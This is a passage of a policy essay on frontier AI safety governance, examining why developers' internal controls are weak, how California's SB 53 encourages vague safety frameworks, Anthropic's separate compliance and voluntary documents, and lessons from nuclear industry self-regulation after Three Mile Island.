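This argument's premises are largely sound. Bommasani and colleagues wrote in 2025 that AI lacked a rigorous science of evaluation. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reviews OpenAI's proposal for a federal law clause by clause. Several of the proposal's main duties depend on methods that nobody has agreed on, including ways to measure loss of control and how far AI is speeding up its own development. The proposal would leave these methods for a government centre to develop later, together with the companies the centre would be measuring.

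In *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the median company scores 22 points below the best provisions combined in risk analysis and 55 points below them in risk governance. The median company therefore has plenty of good governance to copy but little good risk analysis. SaferAI suggests that better risk analysis may depend on developing new methods, while better governance may depend on more companies adopting existing practices.

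OpenAI and the South Korean internet company Naver each scored 90 per cent for having a board committee that oversees risk, while nine of the twelve companies scored 10 per cent or less. Setting up such a committee requires no advance in AI research. Nine companies also scored zero on looking for previously unknown risks, although OpenAI had promised a dedicated team for this in its first framework.

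The figure of 55 points is weaker evidence against the immaturity explanation than it appears, because SaferAI's criteria for risk analysis may be harder to meet and some of the best governance marks went to G42, which is not a leading developer and whose framework SaferAI helped to write. But the two leaders also differ from each other on governance. OpenAI scored 90 per cent for its safety advisory group and zero for an executive risk officer, while Anthropic scored 10 per cent for an advisory committee and 75 per cent for a risk officer. They may regard these as substitutes, but neither company needed a scientific discovery to copy the other.

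A better defence of waiting is that a risk officer who cannot tell how dangerous a model is has little basis for objecting, so a company might reasonably create the post later. This is fair for some decisions, but an internal auditor can check whether an approval came before a release without knowing how dangerous the model was. Poor measurement also makes independent challenge more valuable, because the safety team and the launch team cannot use the numbers to settle an argument.

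Immature science is therefore a good explanation for missing risk tolerances and a poor one for missing internal auditors.

### Fast-changing technology

The best evidence on daily practice comes from *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed 161 studies of people working on AI in companies. Some of these people struggled to keep documentation current as their models changed. Lawmakers are slower still. Khan points out that four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, there was no settled definition of a reportable incident.

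When new models come out, the content of a test becomes obsolete much faster than the rules that govern model approval. A list of jailbreaks may be out of date within weeks, but a rule that a named person must approve each model before use would have made sense in 2019 and still does. Frequent releases are also a reason to have an automated gate, since nobody can check every version by hand.

Companies also cause some of the instability themselves, since faster progress in AI does not require them to keep moving their safety staff around. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked on responsible AI at technology companies. These staff had lost the contacts and knowledge they relied on because of frequent reorganisations.

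### Rivals

Some safety frameworks refer openly to competitors. SaferAI notes that the third version of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company justify a deployment partly by how little it adds to the risk from competitors' models. Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. If every company may relax its safeguards to match the least careful one, one company can lower the standard for all. According to Gallagher, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that the company could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

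Competition can also raise standards. According to Williams and Freund, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy commits the company to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and would cost about the same to implement.

Anthropic abandoned its promise to pause, which fits the prediction that companies drop expensive commitments. Competition could also explain weak governance, such as the lack of internal auditors. An auditor's salary is trivial beside the cost of a training run, but an independent auditor or risk officer can delay a launch, and that is expensive.

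Competitive pressure may limit what AI companies will promise, but it can't account for a fourfold difference between competitors' governance scores. In SaferAI's study, Anthropic scored 49 per cent on governance and OpenAI 35. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI faced the same competition and scored 12, 15 and 16, all below the median.

Companies other than frontier developers also face pressure to launch. More than 120 of the 161 papers in the review by Deng and colleagues mention that companies gave responsible-AI work lower priority than other AI development. Start-ups found it hardest to make room for such work because they were struggling to survive. Ordinary commercial pressure would probably weaken controls even without a race to build the most capable model.

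### Staff without authority

The ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed mostly found their co-workers willing to help, but ran into difficulty when a recommendation might delay a launch. Companies rewarded staff for frequent launches and measurable gains, and prevented harms are hard to measure. Ethics staff had little authority, so they had to persuade people one by one, and anyone who objected took a personal risk. Ali and colleagues also cite a survey in which 80 per cent of algorithm auditors had made recommendations that nobody implemented.

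Even staff assigned to responsible AI often lack the necessary expertise, according to more than 120 of the papers that Deng and colleagues reviewed. In one study, many practitioners ran all the fairness metrics in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to argue that their model was fair.

Most of this evidence comes from interviews and surveys, and people in most departments would say they need more staff and influence. Ali and colleagues contacted over 150 people, many of whom declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements. The studies in the larger review deal mostly with fairness, transparency and privacy in ordinary products. Frontier developers can afford excellent specialists, so a lack of skill probably explains less in their case.

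A lack of authority needs a separate explanation from a lack of expertise, because training an expert on deceptive models takes years, while a chief executive could give the head of safety a veto immediately. A chief executive who has not done so may be worried about rivals, or may see no need because the company already appears well governed.

### Decoupling and the limits of audit

In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often adopt formal structures to look legitimate, while daily work continues much as before. Boiral found this decoupling in organisations certified to the environmental standard. Ali and colleagues illustrate it with a school whose principal introduces a formal programme to improve teaching but seldom visits classrooms to see whether teachers follow it.

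Later researchers distinguished two forms of decoupling. In policy-practice decoupling, staff do not follow the policy. At the company with the release gate, this would happen if researchers routinely used copies of a model that bypassed the gate. In means-ends decoupling, staff follow the policy but it does not achieve its purpose. Every model would go through the gate with a signed test record, but the tests would reveal little about the danger.

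Ali and colleagues draw on work by Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell, who argued that means-ends decoupling, in which an organisation follows a policy that doesn't achieve its purpose, has become more common. Outsiders now demand transparency, so a company that ignores its own policy risks a scandal, but one that follows an ineffective policy may never be found out. This decoupling is most likely where results are hard to measure, as they are in AI safety. An auditor who samples approvals could catch researchers bypassing the approval gate but might not notice that the tests are useless.

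Michael Power, an accounting professor, raised a related worry about audits in *The Audit Society* (1997) and later work. *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (Frimpong, 2026) summarises his argument that organisations use procedures, documents and audits to reduce uncertainty and gain legitimacy, and can end up managing what they can document and defend instead of the risk itself. For example, a frontier developer might prefer a standard test with a clear pass mark to three weeks of open-ended attacks by a skilled tester because the test is easier to show to an auditor, even if the attacks would reveal more.

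Decoupling need not be permanent. Deng and colleagues found it in early studies, in which staff often tested for fairness informally or only after a public scandal. Studies published since 2023 describe dedicated jobs, routine fairness tests and committees that oversee the work. Some companies now count good documentation towards an employee's performance targets. This is progress, but such targets also reward people for producing documents, and staff in several studies feared their work was becoming box-ticking.

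Ethics staff have found ways to connect their work to decisions. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) describes "piggybacking", in which they add ethics questions to an existing procedure such as a privacy review. Product teams already go through that review, so ethics staff do not have to create a new one and persuade everyone to use it.

The idea that documents are enough fits much of what outsiders can observe, including the many published frameworks and the few published tests of controls. But outsiders would see the same pattern if companies had good controls and kept them secret. Some companies also spend heavily on controls that few outsiders can see. OpenAI's new monitoring uses far more computing power than a company would use for appearances alone, but OpenAI built it after a public incident, when documents were no longer enough.

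### Laws that enforce a company's own promises

California's SB 53 requires developers to follow the safety frameworks they write. Suppose a company is choosing between "we will retest every model within 30 days of a major update" and "we will retest models as appropriate". Retesting a model on day 40 would break the precise promise and could lead to a fine, but it would probably satisfy the vague one. The company's lawyers will prefer the vague wording even if its engineers intend to retest within 30 days.

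*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that under the law a company could write that it does essentially nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant, and could discard a commitment by publishing a new policy. The law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) similarly concludes that SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intent".

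The fine alone gives companies little reason to keep their safety promises vague. Legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Gallagher reported in 2026 that Anthropic's annual revenue was approaching $20 billion. At that rate, the company would earn $1 million in about 26 minutes. An official finding that a company broke its safety promises could cost it much more through lawsuits and lost trust.

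The frameworks of xAI and Google DeepMind became vaguer in 2025. Google DeepMind's earlier version described one danger as AI research accelerating, and gave twice the 2020–2024 rate as an example. The new version refers only to "historical rates". This is weak evidence that the law caused the changes, because neither company gave a clear justification and both had other reasons to want flexibility.

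Legal pressure can improve practice while making the documents vaguer. Deng and colleagues found that staff often used existing or expected regulation to persuade their managers to pay for responsible-AI work. A company might therefore hire more testers because of SB 53 but, on its lawyers' advice, promise less about what the testers will do.

Legislators could reduce the incentive to be vague by requiring every framework to include certain specifics, such as a named approver and a deadline for retesting. They could also reduce the penalty for a company that promptly reports its own breach. Without a change like these, the compulsory audits in Illinois may mostly confirm that companies have kept easy promises.

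### Anthropic's two safety documents

In December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. It kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document, explaining that the policy describes what it believes best practice should be, even where that goes beyond the law or differs from it. According to the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company also wants to keep the policy focused on its most important measures and deal with other legal requirements elsewhere.

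Gallagher calls the compliance framework "significantly thinner" because it defines risk tiers without attaching binding safeguards to them. In this account, only Anthropic's vague commitments are legally binding. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the compliance framework, because the company designed it to be easy to follow. SaferAI also judged the voluntary policy more comprehensive and chose to score it.

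When Anthropic endorsed the bill in 2025, it cited its own voluntary policy as an example of the practices the law would formalise. That December it wrote that the law ensured such commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". Two months later it dropped the promise to pause, openly and with long explanations. The statement was therefore literally true, but many readers would have expected the law to offer more protection.

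Putting the promise in the legal document probably would not have saved it. SB 53 lets a company loosen its framework as long as it publishes its reasons, which Anthropic did anyway. But if the promise had been in that document, Anthropic could have been fined for breaking it while it was in force.

Anthropic has a reasonable defence for keeping two documents. A company that can be fined for breaking any commitment in a document will remove the most ambitious ones, so a voluntary policy may contain goals that lawyers would remove from a binding one. The compliance framework is also broader in one respect, because it covers cyber offence, which the voluntary policy dropped in February 2026. But readers should not have to compare two long documents to find out which promises are enforceable. Anthropic could solve this by marking each commitment in the voluntary policy that also appears in the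 compliance framework.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A panel appointed by President Jimmy Carter recommended a new safety body, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). The electricity companies created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later in 1979. Membership is voluntary, but every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs.

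INPO collects operating data from its members, turns the best methods it finds into guidance for the others, and sends teams to inspect each plant. Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that the chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, describes these reviews as "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". In his newsletter, Devanney attributes the reviews' quality to the inspectors, who were experienced plant operators and knew where to look for problems.

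INPO relied on regulation and insurance as well as goodwill. The NRC's own rules are compulsory, and it has delegated some of its oversight of training programmes to INPO. The two bodies also prepared the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) together. Insurers refer to INPO's practices when deciding whether to cover a reactor and at what price, and Devanney thinks a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

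The Price-Anderson Act, a federal law, gave the companies another reason to care about one another's plants. If an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, the other operators must help pay. Public opinion had a similar effect, because people who lost confidence in one plant were likely to turn against all of them.

| Condition | Nuclear power | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
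| A frightening accident | Three Mile Island | Serious incidents in 2026, but no catastrophe |
| Shared losses | Operators help to pay for accidents at other plants | No comparable pool |
| Experienced reviewers | Former and current plant operators | A small number of specialists, many employed by developers |
| Stable, comparable operations | Mostly large conventional reactors | Secret methods that change within months |
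| Support from a regulator | Compulsory federal rules | State laws, but no operating licence to lose |
| Support from insurers | INPO's practices affect cover and price | No duty under the state laws to insure against catastrophe |

The evidence suggests but does not prove that INPO itself made plants safer. The United States has had no nuclear accident comparable to Three Mile Island since 1979, and a 1998 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology linked INPO's work to fewer unexpected shutdowns. Even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, so members could see a financial benefit. But federal regulation also became stricter after Three Mile Island, and much of the praise for INPO comes from people in the industry.

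INPO is now having trouble recruiting newcomers. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. An adviser to one start-up said it was too early to commit fully, partly because INPO developed its methods for much larger reactors. Frontier developers could make the same argument, and they compete more directly than electricity companies did in 1979.

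Legislators could create some of the missing conditions without waiting for a catastrophe. For example, they could require developers to share equally any damages above the first $1 billion. If one of five developers caused $11 billion of harm, each of the five would pay $2 billion of the excess. Developers would therefore have a strong reason to demand inspections of one another. But the rule would be unfair to careful developers, and a court might struggle to decide whose model had contributed to an attack. Developers would also need inspectors who could keep their secrets from rivals.

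In 2010, when a presidential commission considered an offshore drilling equivalent of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said that any such body would have to supplement strong federal regulation. That advice seems right for AI too, because INPO's inspectors could always rely on a regulator that could close a plant.

### The case against fixing the rules now

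Some people argue that developers and governments are right not to adopt rigid controls yet. *Trust but Verify* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may entrench ineffective rules, while one that waits may leave people unprotected. Governor Newsom made a similar argument in his 2024 veto of SB 1047. In the veto message, which the California State Assembly quotes, he agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe but objected to a solution that lacked an empirical analysis of where AI was heading.

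If a 2023 law had copied Anthropic's three-month testing deadline and sixfold safety buffer, it might still bind developers to rules that the company itself soon abandoned. Bommasani and colleagues warn that early choices can shape policy for a long time, so a bad first standard may be hard to remove.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, considers SB 53's lack of detailed instructions arguably a strength, because the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. Gallagher partly agrees that policymakers should not write technical standards, and suggests that governments set the required outcomes and license private bodies to develop the methods.

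Khan points out that American agencies cannot rewrite binding rules at will, so relying on an agency to update its rules is less of a compromise than it seems. Agencies normally have to publish a proposal, invite comments and justify the change. This is slow, but it protects the public from an agency that quietly adopts whatever the best-informed company recommends.

These arguments are strong against fixing a particular test, threshold or percentage in law. They are much weaker against requiring a named decision-maker, a record of each approval and an independent check, which would all still be useful if every test changed next year. Delay can also entrench bad habits, because a developer that grows for five years without independent auditors will find it harder to bring them in than if it had used them from the start.

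Frimpong's more radical objection is that additional regulation can reduce an organisation's control over its AI. He distinguishes formal governance, such as committees and policies, from the ability to change or stop a system. As regulation grows, a company may divide authority among too many departments, create committees with no power, depend more on outside suppliers, and become too slow to intervene.

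At the company with the release gate, the head of safety might once have been able to withdraw a model within an hour. After several new laws, the company's records would look better, but it would have less control because the legal, risk, security and communications departments would all have to agree to a withdrawal. If somebody published a serious jailbreak on a Friday evening, the model could stay in use until Monday while each department waited for another to take responsibility.

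Frimpong presents this as a hypothesis and does not test it. The worry about suppliers applies more to banks and hospitals than to frontier developers, which own their models. Regulation can also concentrate authority. Illinois may do this by requiring auditors to assess whether the responsible senior staff have real power. But the danger of slow decisions is plausible enough for regulators to check. They could have developers rehearse withdrawing a model before and after a new rule takes effect, and compare the times. NVIDIA already promises regular safety drills in its framework.
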